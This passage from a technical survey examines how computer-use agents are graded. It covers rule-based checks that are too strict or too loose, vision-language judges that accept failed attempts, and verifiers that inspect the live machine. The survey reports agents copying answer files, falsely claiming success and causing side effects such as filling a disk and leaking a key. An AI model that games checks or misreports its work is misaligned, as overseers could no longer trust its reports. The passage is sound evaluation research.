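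The reviewers often disagreed. On the 104 attempts they all labelled, one model considered 7.7% of the verdicts wrong and one group of people considered 20.2% wrong. Without screenshots, the two models found only 8 and 6 wrong rejections, instead of 14 and 10.

Because every attempt in the sample was a recorded failure, this audit cannot show how often a check accepts bad work.

### One wrong number in 38 documents

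Shi and colleagues tested for that error at Scale AI. Scale sells training data and environments to AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in showing that good checks are hard to write. But the test examined Scale's own checks, and the result reflected poorly on them.

Coding models wrote 603 checks for Scale's training tasks. Each check gave full marks to the reference answer, a finished document that Scale considered correct. For 38 tasks, including work in finance, law and engineering, the researchers changed only the most important number in a correct document and ran the check again. None of the 38 checks failed the altered document. 25 still gave it a perfect score, and the other 13 detected the error but lowered the score by only 0.4% to 10.7%.

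Programmers call this method mutation testing. They put a bug into a program on purpose to see whether its tests fail. A corrupted document is almost perfect, as a capable agent's failures may well be, and Wang and colleagues' two test states don't cover that case. The test shows what would happen if an agent made such an error, but not how often agents do.

In another of Scale's measurements, which had looked much better, its checks agreed with its model judge on 99.5% of the items that the judge passed. But if most of those items were correct, a check could agree almost perfectly without being able to detect an error.

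The small deductions come from weighted averaging. A check of this type tests many items and computes

score = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

where sᵢ is 1 if the document passes item *i* and 0 if it doesn't, and the weights wᵢ add up to 1. Suppose a memo has to report a company's quarterly loss, and the check has 40 items of equal weight, one of which is the size of the loss. If the memo gives $24 million instead of $2.4 million, it fails that item and scores 39/40, or 0.975. The deduction always equals the weight of the failed items. A deduction of 0.4% therefore means that the most important number in the document carried one part in 250 of the score.

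In training, such a score can favour the wrong attempt:

| | Loss | Formatting items missed | Score | Score with a hard gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt A | right | 2 | 0.950 | 0.950 |
| Attempt B | wrong | 0 | 0.975 | 0 |

If these are the only two attempts in the group, the formula for A_i given earlier subtracts their mean, 0.9625, and divides by their standard deviation, 0.0125. Attempt B gets +1 and attempt A gets −1. The scores differ by only 0.025, but training favours B's memo, which has the wrong loss, as strongly as if B had scored 1 and A had scored 0.

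The last column shows the remedy Shi and colleagues propose, a *hard gate*. This is a condition the document must meet to earn any credit, here the correct loss. Documents that pass the gate can still earn partial credit on the other items. With the gate, A gets +1 and B gets −1.

Scale also found checks that agents could satisfy with little or no work. Some scored a blank template or an unedited original file above 80%. Others looked for certain numbers anywhere in the document, so an agent could pass by listing them without building the table the user wanted. In one task, the same figures earned credit three times, in a spreadsheet, a report and a set of slides. One agent opened the file of expected answers and copied it, a form of reward hacking that more careful weighting would not prevent.

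### Grading in OSWorld 2.0

Scale's article also criticises *OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), XLANG Lab's public successor to the *OSWorld* benchmark. It has 108 tasks, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. Tasks have 27.25 checkpoints on average, and an attempt earns partial credit for those that its final state meets. Code decides most checkpoints. A model judge decides the rest, which make up 11.53% of the total score and never more than half of the score for any one task. The best agent tested had an average partial score of 54.8% but fully completed only 20.6% of the tasks.

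Yuan and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) tests a different agent system on the same benchmark and uses Qwen3.7-Plus both to run the agent and to judge it. Any difference between their scores may therefore come partly from the use of different judges.

Shi and colleagues object to two tasks. In task 010, the agent has to read emails, find an approval letter among decoys and compile a checklist from ten files. According to Scale, the check makes a single comparison with a reference file and returns 0 or 1. On the public leaderboard, a leading model scored 0 on this task and two weaker ones scored 1. In task 018, the agent has to arrange a meeting by email and calendar. Scale says a small difference in format or timing reduces the score to zero.

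The complaint about task 010 is compatible with the paper's description, since some tasks could have only one checkpoint even though the average is 27.25. But the leaderboard result is weak evidence of bad grading, because a stronger model sometimes fails where a weaker one succeeds, and Scale's article doesn't show that the stronger model's checklist was correct. In task 018, a meeting that starts five minutes late may be a harmless variation or a mistake, depending largely on the instruction.

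Yuan and colleagues had tried to prevent both kinds of problem before release. A coding agent wrote tests for each check, two people completed the task, and several leading agents then attempted it. The team looked for correct work that a check scored too low and for ways to earn credit without doing the task. For example, a check for the shortest walking route would pass a driving route if it tested only the stops along the way. When many results could be right, the team made the instruction more specific or dropped the task. Their paper appeared in June 2026 and Scale's article in September, so the paper does not address the two complaints.

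### Too strict, too loose, blind to side effects

The audits find three separate faults in state checks, and the check for even a small programming task can have all of them. For code, the usual state check is a set of unit tests, short programs that run the agent's code and compare its output with the expected result. Suppose a user asks an agent to stop an online shop from crashing when the basket is empty. The tests are too strict if they call a function named `basket_total` because the original programmer's repair had one, since they will reject an equally good repair that uses another name. They are too loose if they try only an empty basket, since they will accept code that returns a total of zero for every customer. Tests of the basket also miss damage elsewhere, such as the agent deleting the shop's order history while it worked.

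For checks that are too strict, Dong and colleagues recommend accepting every solution that the instruction allows and testing each check on valid alternatives. Yuan and colleagues use more tolerant comparisons where they can list the acceptable results. Neither paper measures how many wrong rejections these changes remove. The closest evidence is the audit of *OSWorld-Verified*, which found that 14% of the sampled failures were still valid solutions after about two months of repair. The size of the improvement is unknown because there is no matching figure from before the repair. Developers can also state the required format in the instruction, as Rawles and colleagues do. Such an instruction would have told the agent to answer only "Acadia National Park". This takes little effort, but it helps only when the variation is in the wording of an answer.

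The proposed remedies for loose checks are the corruption test and the hard gate. The corruption test exposed 38 loose checks that the reference answers had not. There is no similar evidence for the hard gate yet, because Shi and colleagues report no second round of corruption tests with gates in place. A gate also makes an overly strict check more harmful. If a gate compares "$2.4 million" with "2,400,000" character by character, a correct memo loses its whole score instead of one item in 40. Developers would need to test each gate with correct variants as well as corrupted ones.

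Side effects are harder to judge, partly because evaluators disagree about whether they should count as failure. Lù and colleagues recorded them separately from success, so an agent that buys the right product and several others can succeed and still get a warning. The benchmarks' rules did not assess side effects.

Model judges are one possible remedy, but they performed poorly on this data. The GPT-4o judge from the table above flagged 91.7% of the attempts that the experts marked for side effects, but only 7.7% of its warnings were correct. The highest precision among the nine judges that answered the question about side effects was 14.1%. The decision models in *To Jev or Not to Jev* also did badly, with F1 scores between 6.5% and 35.3%.

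The alternative is to write extra checks for particular kinds of harm. Yuan and colleagues did this for some of their tasks and found cases of harm. One agent noticed that a machine had about 398 MB of disk space left, downloaded 372 MB of audio files anyway and filled the disk. Another uploaded a software project to GitLab, a code-sharing site, with a file containing a secret access key. Such checks can therefore find harm that a check of the requested result would miss, but these results don't show how much harm they overlook.

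Comparing all the data before and after the attempt, as in the calendar example, catches changes that nobody predicted. But it would probably have missed the leaked key, because the user had asked the agent to upload the project and the key was in one of the project's files.

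## VLM judges compared with human labels

Researchers can test a VLM judge against human labels, as they do with a state check. In the comparison by Lù and colleagues, the most precise judge had a precision of about 70%, but all the agent attempts came from existing web benchmarks. In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote new tasks for four platforms, collected attempts at them, and had people label the attempts. They used these labels to test 27 judges.

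### How OSReward got its labels

Annotators explored Windows and Ubuntu desktops, an Android phone and live websites, and wrote about 1,500 instructions. Other annotators removed those that were ambiguous or impossible, which left about 800. Agents built on Claude, Gemini, Kimi and Qwen models then attempted the remaining instructions. An automatic filter discarded attempts that ran into persistent anti-bot blocks, network failures or frozen machines, so any failure left in the set should be caused by the agent.

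Three annotators independently labelled each of the 1,128 remaining attempts. They read every screenshot, action and piece of reasoning, and had to write down the reasons for their verdict. Under a deliberately strict rule, an attempt failed if the agent gave a correct answer without finding or confirming it in the software. All three annotators agreed on 75% of the attempts, and two senior reviewers examined the other 282 together and decided each one. The team also dropped 109 attempts with quality problems, which left 440 successes and 579 failures. The labelling took about 800 hours.

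These figures also give a rough idea of how reliable a single trained annotator is. In each of the 282 split cases, one annotator disagreed with the other two, so about 8% of individual labels went against the majority.

### Error rates and their direction

Each of the 27 judges received the task instruction, the agent's full written record of reasoning and actions, and the last five screenshots. All were given the same prompt, which warned that the record might contain false claims of success. Each judge gave its verdict in one model call and couldn't open the software.

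Sun and colleagues report "success recall", the share of successes that a judge accepts, and "fail recall", the share of failures that it rejects. The false-negative rate is 100% minus success recall, and the false-positive rate is 100% minus fail recall. The table gives these rates for six of the judges, on the full set and on a harder subset.

| Judge | Accuracy | False positives | False negatives | Accuracy, hard subset | False positives, hard subset | False negatives, hard subset |
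|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.7% | 11.1% | 8.9% | 69.7% | 30.3% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.5% | 12.2% | 8.2% | 67.3% | 32.3% | 33.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.0% | 20.2% | 3.4% | 57.0% | 55.6% | 14.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 83.9% | 7.8% | 27.0% | 63.0% | 22.7% | 69.8% |
| GPT-4o | 81.0% | 31.0% | 3.2% | 39.4% | 82.8% | 9.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 69.4% | 53.7% | 0.2% | 31.1% | 98.5% | 1.2% |
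| Always "fail" | 56.8% | 0% | 100% | 69.7% | 0% | 100% |

Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest accuracy, 89.7%. That is close to the 92% of individual human labels that matched the majority, though the human figure is inflated because each annotator's own vote counts towards the majority.

Of the 27 judges, 23 were lenient, meaning their false-positive rate was higher than their false-negative rate. Sun and colleagues report three wrong acceptances for every wrong rejection, and about two for the strongest judges, but their published error rates imply a larger imbalance. Across the 27 judges, those rates average 23% for false positives and 7% for false negatives, or about 135 wrong acceptances and 30 wrong rejections per judge.

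About two-thirds of all errors were unfinished tasks that a judge accepted. In one published case, the agent had to run `git status`, which lists changed files in a software project. The command never appeared in the terminal, but the agent reported that it had done the work. Sun and colleagues say that accepting unfinished tasks was every judge's most common error, but GPT-5.2's published rates imply that it wrongly rejected about 119 attempts and wrongly accepted only about 45.

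The prompt also affects which kind of error a judge makes more often. *CUARewardBench* (Youtu-Agent Team, 2025), a benchmark from Tencent, tested seven models as judges on 272 human-labelled attempts at *OSWorld* tasks. The most accurate model, GLM-4.5V, had a false-positive rate of 29% and a false-negative rate of 7% when the prompt asked only whether the task succeeded. When the prompt also asked it to list redundant steps and find the first mistake, the rates were 17% and 23%. A developer can therefore make a judge stricter by rewording the prompt, but the judge will also reject more successful attempts.

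### The hard subset

OSReward-Hard contains 284 attempts. The team started with 373 candidates, most of which had split the three annotators. They reviewed each one again, corrected 18 labels and returned 89 attempts to the full set. They returned some because the disagreement hadn't come from real difficulty, and others to get a particular mix of platforms and outcomes. About 30% of the remaining attempts are successes and 70% are failures, a ratio chosen to expose judges that accept failed attempts as successes. The published rates imply 86 successes and 198 failures.

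A program that always answered "fail" would be right on 198 of the 284 attempts, or 69.7%. This is the same accuracy as Claude Opus 4.8 and higher than the average judge's 52%. But the program would be useless for training, because it would give every attempt the same reward. The program and Claude Opus 4.8 differ in balanced accuracy, the average of success recall and fail recall, which is 50% for the program and 69.7% for Claude Opus 4.8.

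The hard subset is weak evidence of how often judges are wrong on ordinary work, because the team selected it for difficulty. People found it hard too. When three annotators split two to one, at most two of them are right, so their initial labels on such attempts were at most 67% accurate, and the best judges reached about the same accuracy.

Judges did worst on Windows and best on mobile. They were better at catching an agent's planning mistakes, which are often visible in its written reasoning, than failures that required reading the screen closely. In one spreadsheet task, for instance, the agent entered a plausible formula and saved the file, but the formula returned zero even though the source data on the screen was not zero.

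### What the judges go by

To find out why judges are lenient, Sun and colleagues changed one part of the input at a time and compared the new verdicts with the old ones.

| Change | Effect on accuracy | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Last three screenshots, or the first and last two, instead of the last five | less than 0.5 points | 5–7% |
| No reasoning text, but actions kept | −1.8 points | 11.6% |
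| No reasoning or action text | −7.2 points | 22.7% |
| Same input, run again with random sampling | little change | 6–9% |

Varying the number of final screenshots from one to sixteen changed accuracy by two or three points, with no trend. Removing the text did the most harm on websites, where what the agent typed often shows its intention but the last few screenshots don't.

Sun and colleagues conclude that judges rely more on the agent's account than on the screen, and are therefore likely to pass a failed attempt that ends with a confident claim of success. The tests support this only in part. Judges did get much of their information from the text, but accuracy fell without it, so on balance the text helped. Most of the benefit came from the list of actions, since removing the reasoning alone lowered accuracy by only 1.8 points. Every version of the screenshot test included at least one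 screenshot, so the results show that the choice of screenshots matters little, not that judges ignore them. A more direct test would change only the agent's closing message in failed attempts and count how many verdicts change.

*Video-Based Reward Modeling for Computer-Use Agents* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave judges the instruction and a video with one frame per step, but no text from the agent. Qwen3-VL 8B accepted 50% of successes and about 14% of failures in this study, compared with 99.8% of successes and 40% of failures in OSReward, where it received the agent's text. Sun and colleagues' explanation predicts lower acceptance without the text, but the two studies used different attempts and prompts, so the missing text may not account for the whole change. GPT-5.2 was strict in both studies.

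Song and colleagues also trained their own video judge, ExeVRM. To keep long recordings manageable, it discards parts of the image that are uniform or haven't changed since an earlier frame. On 789 test cases, ExeVRM had 84.7% accuracy and 87.7% recall, compared with 80.3% and 74.7% for the best general model, Seed-2.0 Pro.

That lead depends on how the researchers created the failed examples. For three-quarters of the test cases, they took recordings of successful work and had GPT-5.2 write instructions, some of which did not match the recordings. A judge may detect a video of the wrong task more easily than an unfinished attempt at the right one. The remaining quarter is real agent attempts at *OSWorld* tasks, labeled by the benchmark's own checks. On these, ExeVRM scored 82.5%, the same as GPT-5.2 and slightly below Seed-2.0 Pro at 85.1%.

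### Reruns, votes and abstentions

A judge's accuracy can stay the same from one run to the next while its individual verdicts change. Sun and colleagues ran judges repeatedly on the same input with some randomness in word choice, and 6–9% of the verdicts changed. These changes mostly cancel out in a benchmark score, but in training each verdict counts individually. If the changes are independent, judging groups of eight attempts a second time would change at least one reward in roughly 40–50% of the groups.

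Longer reasoning helped the weak judges most, adding 2.8 points to the accuracy of Qwen3-VL 8B and 0.4 to that of Claude Opus 4.6. A majority vote among the top three judges was only about one point more accurate than the best single judge and cost several times as much.

Voting works well when judges make different mistakes, but these judges tended to fail on the same attempts. Sun and colleagues measure how often two judges agree with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

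κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of attempts on which the two agree and p_e is the share expected by chance. For example, two judges that each accept 90% of attempts at random will agree on 82% of them, so an observed agreement of 82% gives a κ of 0. Perfect agreement gives a κ of 1. The top judges had a κ of about 0.71 with one another.

Sun and colleagues also report that at least one judge in the pool gave the right verdict for 99% of attempts, and they suggest weighting votes by confidence. The 99% figure is weak evidence that weighting would work, because a pool of two programs, one that always accepts and one that always rejects, would score 100%.

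Another option is to give no verdict when judges disagree. The Youtu-Agent Team combined three judges, built from two models and two prompts, and kept a verdict only when all three agreed. The published percentages imply that the judges agreed on 178 of the 272 attempts and were wrong on 15 of those, or 8%. The other 94 attempts, about a third, got no verdict. A developer can replace them by running the agent more often, but judges probably disagree about the difficult attempts, so the agent would get less training on those. The team did not test the method in training.

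### The price of a verdict

Judging all 1,019 attempts once cost $86 with Claude Opus 4.8 and $45 with GPT-5.5, or about 8 and 4 cents per verdict. Sun and colleagues calculate that a small training run with 200 updates, 16 tasks per update and 16 attempts per task would need 51,200 verdicts, which would cost about $4,000 with Claude Opus 4.8.

A finished state check can score any number of attempts, whereas each verdict from a VLM judge adds to the cost. One group of 16 verdicts from Claude Opus 4.8 costs about $1.35, while Wang and colleagues report $0.43 for a task and its generated check. Even if the true cost of the check is higher, it will be cheaper than the judge with enough attempts.

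To make judging cheaper, Sun and colleagues trained two smaller judges, OS-Shepherd-9B and OS-Shepherd-35B, with 9 billion and 35 billion parameters. Human labels for the training data would have cost too much, so several strong judges labelled the attempts instead. The team kept an attempt only if the judges were nearly unanimous and none of the strongest dissented. This left about 70,000 attempts, each with a judge's written reasoning for the smaller judges to imitate. A second stage used reinforcement learning on about 3,100 examples, mostly false successes that the model judged wrongly at first but sometimes got right on later tries.

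| Judge | Cost for the full set | Accuracy, full set | Accuracy, hard subset | Balanced accuracy, hard subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $86.04 | 89.7% | 69.7% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | $45.44 | 89.5% | 67.3% | 67.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | $2.02 | 87.0% | 57.0% | 65.2% |
| OS-Shepherd-9B | $1.36 | 86.1% | 60.2% | 61.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, before training | $1.36 | 76.7% | 39.4% | 55.9% |

On the full set, training reduced the 9B model's false-positive rate from 40% to 14% but raised its false-negative rate from 1% to 13%. The first stage produced most of the accuracy gain, and the second mainly made the judge stricter. The 35B model did no better on the full set but slightly better on the hard subset.

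OS-Shepherd-9B is far cheaper than the best judges, and anyone can run it on their own machines. Its advantage over Gemini 3 Flash is smaller than Sun and colleagues suggest. OS-Shepherd-9B is more accurate on the hard subset, but 70% of that subset are failures, which favours strict judges. Gemini 3 Flash has higher balanced accuracy.

Strong judges tend to make the same mistakes, so a unanimous verdict in the labelling method can be wrong. The method's filter also removes many of the attempts from which a judge could learn the most.

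### Disagreements with desktop checks

Sun and colleagues also compared judges with the state checks of existing benchmarks. Agreement depended more on the platform than on the judge. The best judges agreed with the checks on close to 90% of verdicts on *AndroidWorld*, and came within about six percentage points of that on *WebArena*. On desktop tasks, even the best judges agreed with the checks on only about three quarters of verdicts.

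The paper attributes the disagreements to both the checks and the judges, but doesn't quantify how much each contributes. It notes that the checks contain errors, so the judges' true accuracy is probably somewhat higher than their agreement with the checks. But it attributes the desktop disagreements mainly to lenient judging. In 88% of the disagreements on *OSWorld*, the judge accepted an attempt that the check rejected. These cases were most common in long attempts and in applications where the result is hard to verify. Among attempts that the checks rejected, the judges accepted 37% of those with more than 16 steps, compared with 20% of shorter ones.

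An overly strict check would produce the same pattern. Suppose that 14% of the rejected attempts were valid solutions, as in Dong and colleagues' audit of *OSWorld-Verified*, and that the judges accepted them all. Strict checks would then explain most of the 20% for short attempts and well under half of the 37% for long ones. This estimate is rough because the audit used a small sample of different attempts. People would have to review the attempts on which judge and check disagreed to settle the question.

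Sun and colleagues attribute the judge's errors on long attempts to its limited view, since the last five screenshots often aren't enough to confirm everything a long task required. But in their own test, sixteen screenshots were no better than five. Extra screenshots may help only if the judge can identify the relevant ones.

### Microsoft's Universal Verifier

*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* describes the Universal Verifier, which has a procedure for finding those screenshots. Researchers at Microsoft built the verifier for web tasks, and it splits the judgment into many model calls.

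The first call writes a list of scoring criteria from the instruction alone. In early versions, one call both wrote the list and scored the attempt, and the criteria tended to fit whatever the agent had done. The early lists also included requirements the user never gave. For example, one task was to find a concert on the ticket site Eventbrite and songs by its performers on Spotify. The list also required ticket prices and links, so an agent that had done the task failed. The researchers attribute about half of the verifier's improvement during development to better lists.

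The verifier then rates how relevant each screenshot is to each criterion and examines the few most relevant ones for each. It scores the criteria twice, first from the agent's text and then with the screenshots, which take precedence when the two conflict. This helps catch invented or mistaken claims. In one case, an agent reported that an image-captioning model had improved a score by 6.2%, while the page the agent had read gave 2.8%. The verifier uses a separate call to check for side effects, such as an unrequested item in a shopping cart. In a typical attempt with 47 screenshots, the whole procedure took 65 model calls.

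The result consists of a process score, which measures how well the agent worked, and an outcome verdict on whether the user got what they asked for. If a login page blocks an agent that has no password, the agent can earn full marks for process and still fail on outcome. The process score also penalizes each mistake only once. In one task, an agent had to find who had the longest last name among the members of two boy bands and report his net worth. It lost points for choosing Timberlake instead of Kirkpatrick, but kept the points for reporting Timberlake's net worth.

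The researchers tested the verifier on two sets of attempts by Fara-7B, a small web agent from Microsoft. Their own experts labelled 140 attempts, and annotators managed by the company Browserbase labelled another 106. They compared the verifier with WebJudge and with the judge from the *WebVoyager* benchmark, which receives the screenshots and the agent's final answer but not its actions. The table shows error rates for the outcome verdict.

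| Judge and model | False positives, internal set | False negatives, internal set | False positives, Browserbase set | False negatives, Browserbase set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 8% | 31% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 26% | 29% |
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 28% | 18% |

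The Universal Verifier rarely accepted a failed attempt, but it rejected almost a third of the successful ones. It accepted 8% of the failed attempts in the Browserbase set, but Fara-7B succeeded in only about one in six attempts there, so roughly a third of the attempts that the verifier accepted were failures. The internal set contains about 59 failures, so few that a verifier that accepted none of them could still have a true false-positive rate of up to 5%.

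The researchers attribute the Universal Verifier's advantage to its design rather than its model, and it did agree best with the human labels when all three systems used GPT-5.2. But its very low false-positive rate on the internal set depends heavily on the model. Using GPT-5.2 lowered both baselines' rates on that set to 10% or less, and the Universal Verifier's rate was 36% with GPT-4o.

### Agreement at human level

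The claim that the verifier agrees with people as often as people agree with each other relies on the Browserbase set, where κ was 0.58 between the verifier and the human labels and 0.53 to 0.57 between two annotators. But the annotators gave the labels behind the 0.58 after seeing the verifier's verdict and reasoning. They had first judged each attempt without seeing either, and those blind labels give a κ of only 0.39 with the verifier, compared with 0.57 between annotators. The verifier rejected 62% of the attempts that people had independently called successful.

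After seeing the verifier's reasoning, annotators changed 34 outcome labels, 33 of them to agree with it. Some of the changes were clearly right. One annotator had accepted the car an agent chose as the cheapest certified used Porsche 911, then learned from the verifier's reasoning that the same search results included a cheaper one. But people may also defer to a detailed argument, and the annotators saw no equally detailed argument for the other side. The verifier's accuracy is probably somewhere between its agreement with the blind labels and its agreement with the revised ones.

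One of the researchers spent three weeks and 32 experiments improving the verifier by measuring its agreement with the internal labels on those same 140 attempts, so the results there are probably better than they would be on new data. κ also varied from 0.64 to 0.71 across repeated runs with identical prompts.

A verifier this strict changes benchmark results considerably. On *WebVoyager*, an agent based on GPT-5 had a success rate of 90.6% under the benchmark's own judge and 71.0% under the Universal Verifier. Since the benchmark's judge is lenient and the Universal Verifier rejects many successes, the true rate is probably between the two.

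### Why the two studies differ

The results from OSReward and from Microsoft conflict less than their summaries suggest. GPT-5.2, the model inside the Universal Verifier, was also the strictest of the 27 judges in OSReward. Called once with a plain prompt, it had a false-positive rate of 8% and a false-negative rate of 27%, close to the Universal Verifier's rates on the Browserbase set. Both studies found that a judge can accept very few failures if it also rejects about three in ten successes.

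The studies also define success differently. In OSReward, an agent that adds an item to a cart and later removes it can still succeed, though its score for staying within its instructions is lower. The Universal Verifier nearly always treats an unrequested action with real consequences as a failure, but it is more forgiving in other ways. For example, the outcome can count as a success if the agent books a restaurant table through a different site from the one the user named.

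Finally, Microsoft's human labels cover web tasks attempted by one small agent, while OSReward includes desktop and phone tasks attempted by agents from four model families. Some of these agents may leave more convincing records when they fail. Nobody has published results for the Universal Verifier on OSReward, so it is unknown whether its 65 calls would catch the false successes that a single call missed in the hard subset.

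The people who labelled attempts for OSReward, *CUARewardBench* and the Universal Verifier all worked from recordings. Annotators can miss an unsaved file, and if the judge misses it too, the comparison counts the judge's verdict as correct. The Youtu-Agent Team traced only one of its best judge's 53 errors to a result that no screenshot showed, in a task that required the agent to compress an image to under 600 KB. That count may be too low, because annotators would usually miss such cases too.

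## Tests of judges that inspect the live machine

A judge that works from a recording often can't tell whether the agent saved its file. A model with access to the machine after the attempt can open the file, query the database or look through the menus. Such a *live judge* combines features of both kinds of evaluator, because a model decides what to examine and can examine the stored data directly.

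### How VeriCUA reaches a verdict

VeriCUA, which Sun and colleagues developed at Google and the University of Hong Kong, is a live judge with a fixed procedure. It starts once the agent has stopped:

1. It inspects the machine to find the relevant applications, folders and databases, and learns how their tables are laid out.
2. It writes a list of requirements and marks each as essential or minor. Essential requirements must come from the instruction. What the verifier found on the machine only tells it where to look, so a note saved in an unexpected folder can still pass.
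3. For each essential requirement it writes two checks where possible, which read different parts of the system. A check is a list of read commands and a condition on their output. The condition can be a line of code or a question for a model, for instance about an image.
4. A surrounding program runs the commands and labels the results. File contents, database rows and screenshots taken after an action count as evidence. The agent's closing message is only a claim, which can suggest where to look but can't by itself show that a requirement is met. The program rejects any finding that cites a read that never took place.
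5. Fixed rules combine the findings. One confirmation from stored data marks a requirement as met, but only two separate contradictory reads mark it as unmet. The attempt passes if every essential requirement is met and fails if any is unmet. Otherwise the verifier abstains.

Suppose the agent typed the new time for Dana's meeting but never pressed Save. The verifier would treat the agent's message and keystrokes as claims to check. A database query and a second read through the phone's calendar service would both return the old time, 2 pm, so the verifier would reject the attempt.

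All commands are read-only. The verifier can take a screenshot, but it can't click on anything.

### Comparison with a VLM judge and a generated check

Sun and colleagues compared VeriCUA with two simpler evaluators, a VLM judge and a generated check, on phone tasks, desktop tasks and ScienceBoard, a set of tasks in scientific software. The VLM judge received the instruction and the final screenshot. The generated check was a script that a model wrote for each task without seeing the trajectory or inspecting the application first, and it didn't go through trial runs like those in *CUA-GYM*. All three evaluators and the agents used Gemini 3 Flash.

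| Benchmark | Evaluator | Precision | Recall | Accuracy | False-positive rate | Attempts decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld | VLM judge | 79.3% | 69.7% | 78.4% | 15.4% | 100% |
| AndroidWorld | Generated check | 77.8% | 84.8% | 82.4% | 16.9% | 100% |
| AndroidWorld | VeriCUA | 90.6% | 87.9% | 90.5% | 7.7% | 82% |
| OSWorld | VLM judge | 68.2% | 75.0% | 73.4% | 27.9% | 100% |
| OSWorld | Generated check | 70.6% | 78.1% | 75.9% | 25.9% | 100% |
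| OSWorld | VeriCUA | 80.3% | 71.3% | 79.5% | 13.9% | 78% |
| ScienceBoard | VLM judge | 42.9% | 60.0% | 71.6% | 24.8% | 100% |
| ScienceBoard | Generated check | 50.9% | 72.5% | 76.9% | 21.7% | 100% |
| ScienceBoard | VeriCUA | 77.4% | 60.0% | 86.4% | 5.4% | 70% |

The published false-positive rates for AndroidWorld are inconsistent with the other columns, which imply rates of 14.6%, 19.5% and 7.3%. Those columns also imply that there were only 74 attempts, so changing one verdict would change the accuracy by more than a percentage point.

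The generated check was slightly more accurate than the VLM judge on every benchmark. On OSWorld the difference is nine attempts out of 361, which could easily be due to chance. On ScienceBoard it is 5.3 points, but a program that rejected every attempt would have been right 76.3% of the time, almost as often as the generated check. Sun and colleagues explain that scripts written without inspecting the application can query the wrong locations. The VLM judge was also at a disadvantage, because it saw only one screenshot, while the judges tested on OSReward saw five and the agent's written record. The comparison therefore doesn't show how a strong judge would compare with a carefully tested check.

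VeriCUA had the lowest false-positive rate on all three benchmarks. It also rejected about 80% of the attempts in which an agent wrongly reported success, more than either alternative. But on OSWorld and ScienceBoard, it accepted fewer successful attempts than the generated check did.

### What abstention does to the figures

The table counts every abstention as a rejection. For OSWorld, the published percentages make it possible to separate the two, give or take one attempt:

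| | VeriCUA accepts | VeriCUA rejects | VeriCUA abstains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official check accepts | 114 | 4 | 42 | 160 |
| Official check rejects | 28 | 136 | 37 | 201 |
| Total | 142 | 140 | 79 | 361 |

VeriCUA's false-positive rate of 13.9% (28 of 201 failures) counts 37 failures on which it reached no verdict as if it had judged them correctly. Without those 37, the rate is 28 of 164, or 17%.

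Abstaining lowers any evaluator's false-positive rate when abstentions count as rejections. If the VLM judge had abstained on a random 22% of the OSWorld attempts, its false-positive rate would have fallen from 27.9% to about 22%, but its recall would also have fallen, from 75% to about 59%. VeriCUA did better on both measures, so abstention explains only part of its advantage.

VeriCUA failed to accept 46 of the 160 successful attempts: it rejected four and abstained on the other 42. A training program that gives abstentions a reward of 0 would treat those 42 successes as failures. More than half of all the OSWorld abstentions were successes, so 0 is a poor guess at the missing verdict. The program could instead leave out the undecided attempts. It would lose 22% of its data, but VeriCUA's false-negative rate on the remainder would be about 3%.

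### Errors in the reference

All these figures measure agreement with each benchmark's state check, which can be wrong. Sun and colleagues report that in about 18 of VeriCUA's 28 false positives on OSWorld, the agent had succeeded and the official check was wrong. Without those 18 attempts, VeriCUA's false-positive rate would be 10 out of 183, or 5.5%.

The same correction should be applied to the other two evaluators. If both had accepted the same 18 attempts, their rates would fall to about 21% and 19%, and VeriCUA would keep its lead. But they may also have been right to accept other attempts that the official check rejected.

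In a separate audit of 814 recorded attempts, VeriCUA disagreed with the benchmark's label on 81. A model from another family reviewed those 81 without seeing either verdict. Its review agreed with VeriCUA on 51 and with the benchmark on 20, and was inconclusive on 10. No person decided which verdicts were right. The audit also didn't review the attempts on which VeriCUA and the benchmark agreed, though both could be wrong on those.

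Using a state check as the reference also favours evaluators that work like state checks. If a VLM judge rejects the attempt that shortened Dana's meeting, but the official check tests only the start time, the comparison counts the judge's correct verdict as an error.

### Code reads, screen reads and cost

Sun and colleagues also ran VeriCUA on the 74 AndroidWorld attempts without letting it read data through code, so it had to rely on the screen. It reached a verdict on only 33 attempts, and 29 of those verdicts were correct. With code, it reached a verdict on 61, and 58 were correct. It wrongly accepted three attempts in each case. A file or an application's stored data supported every additional correct verdict.

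Inspecting the machine through code also has gaps, for example when a requirement concerns what an image shows. On a larger set of AndroidWorld attempts, three combined runs with code and structured data agreed with the official check on 81% of attempts. Adding a fourth run that could view images raised agreement to 87%.

On AndroidWorld, one VeriCUA verdict took about 39,200 tokens and 97 seconds, while the generated check took 16,200 tokens and 60 seconds. Sun and colleagues give no price. VeriCUA would need about 2 billion tokens and 1,400 machine-hours for the 51,200 verdicts in the previous section's training run, though many machines can work in parallel. Writing the checks takes about half of the time. The verifier can reuse them for other attempts at the same task, so later verdicts would take fewer tokens and less time.

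### VAGEN and the claim that verifying is easier

VAGEN, the live judge in *Agentic Reward Modeling* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026), has more freedom. It can run shell commands and Python code, and use the mouse and keyboard just as the agent does. Its prompt requires it to start with the evidence that takes the least effort to check, which is the final screenshot and a summary of the agent's actions. It then looks at earlier screenshots, and inspects the live machine only if those aren't enough to decide. It always gives a verdict, with a confidence level.

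In one case, a user asked the agent to turn on "Do Not Disturb" in Ubuntu. The agent clicked the switch, but the panel closed, so no screenshot showed whether the click had worked. The agent reported success. VAGEN looked at two earlier screenshots, opened the panel itself and found the switch still off. It then confirmed this with shell commands and rejected the attempt.

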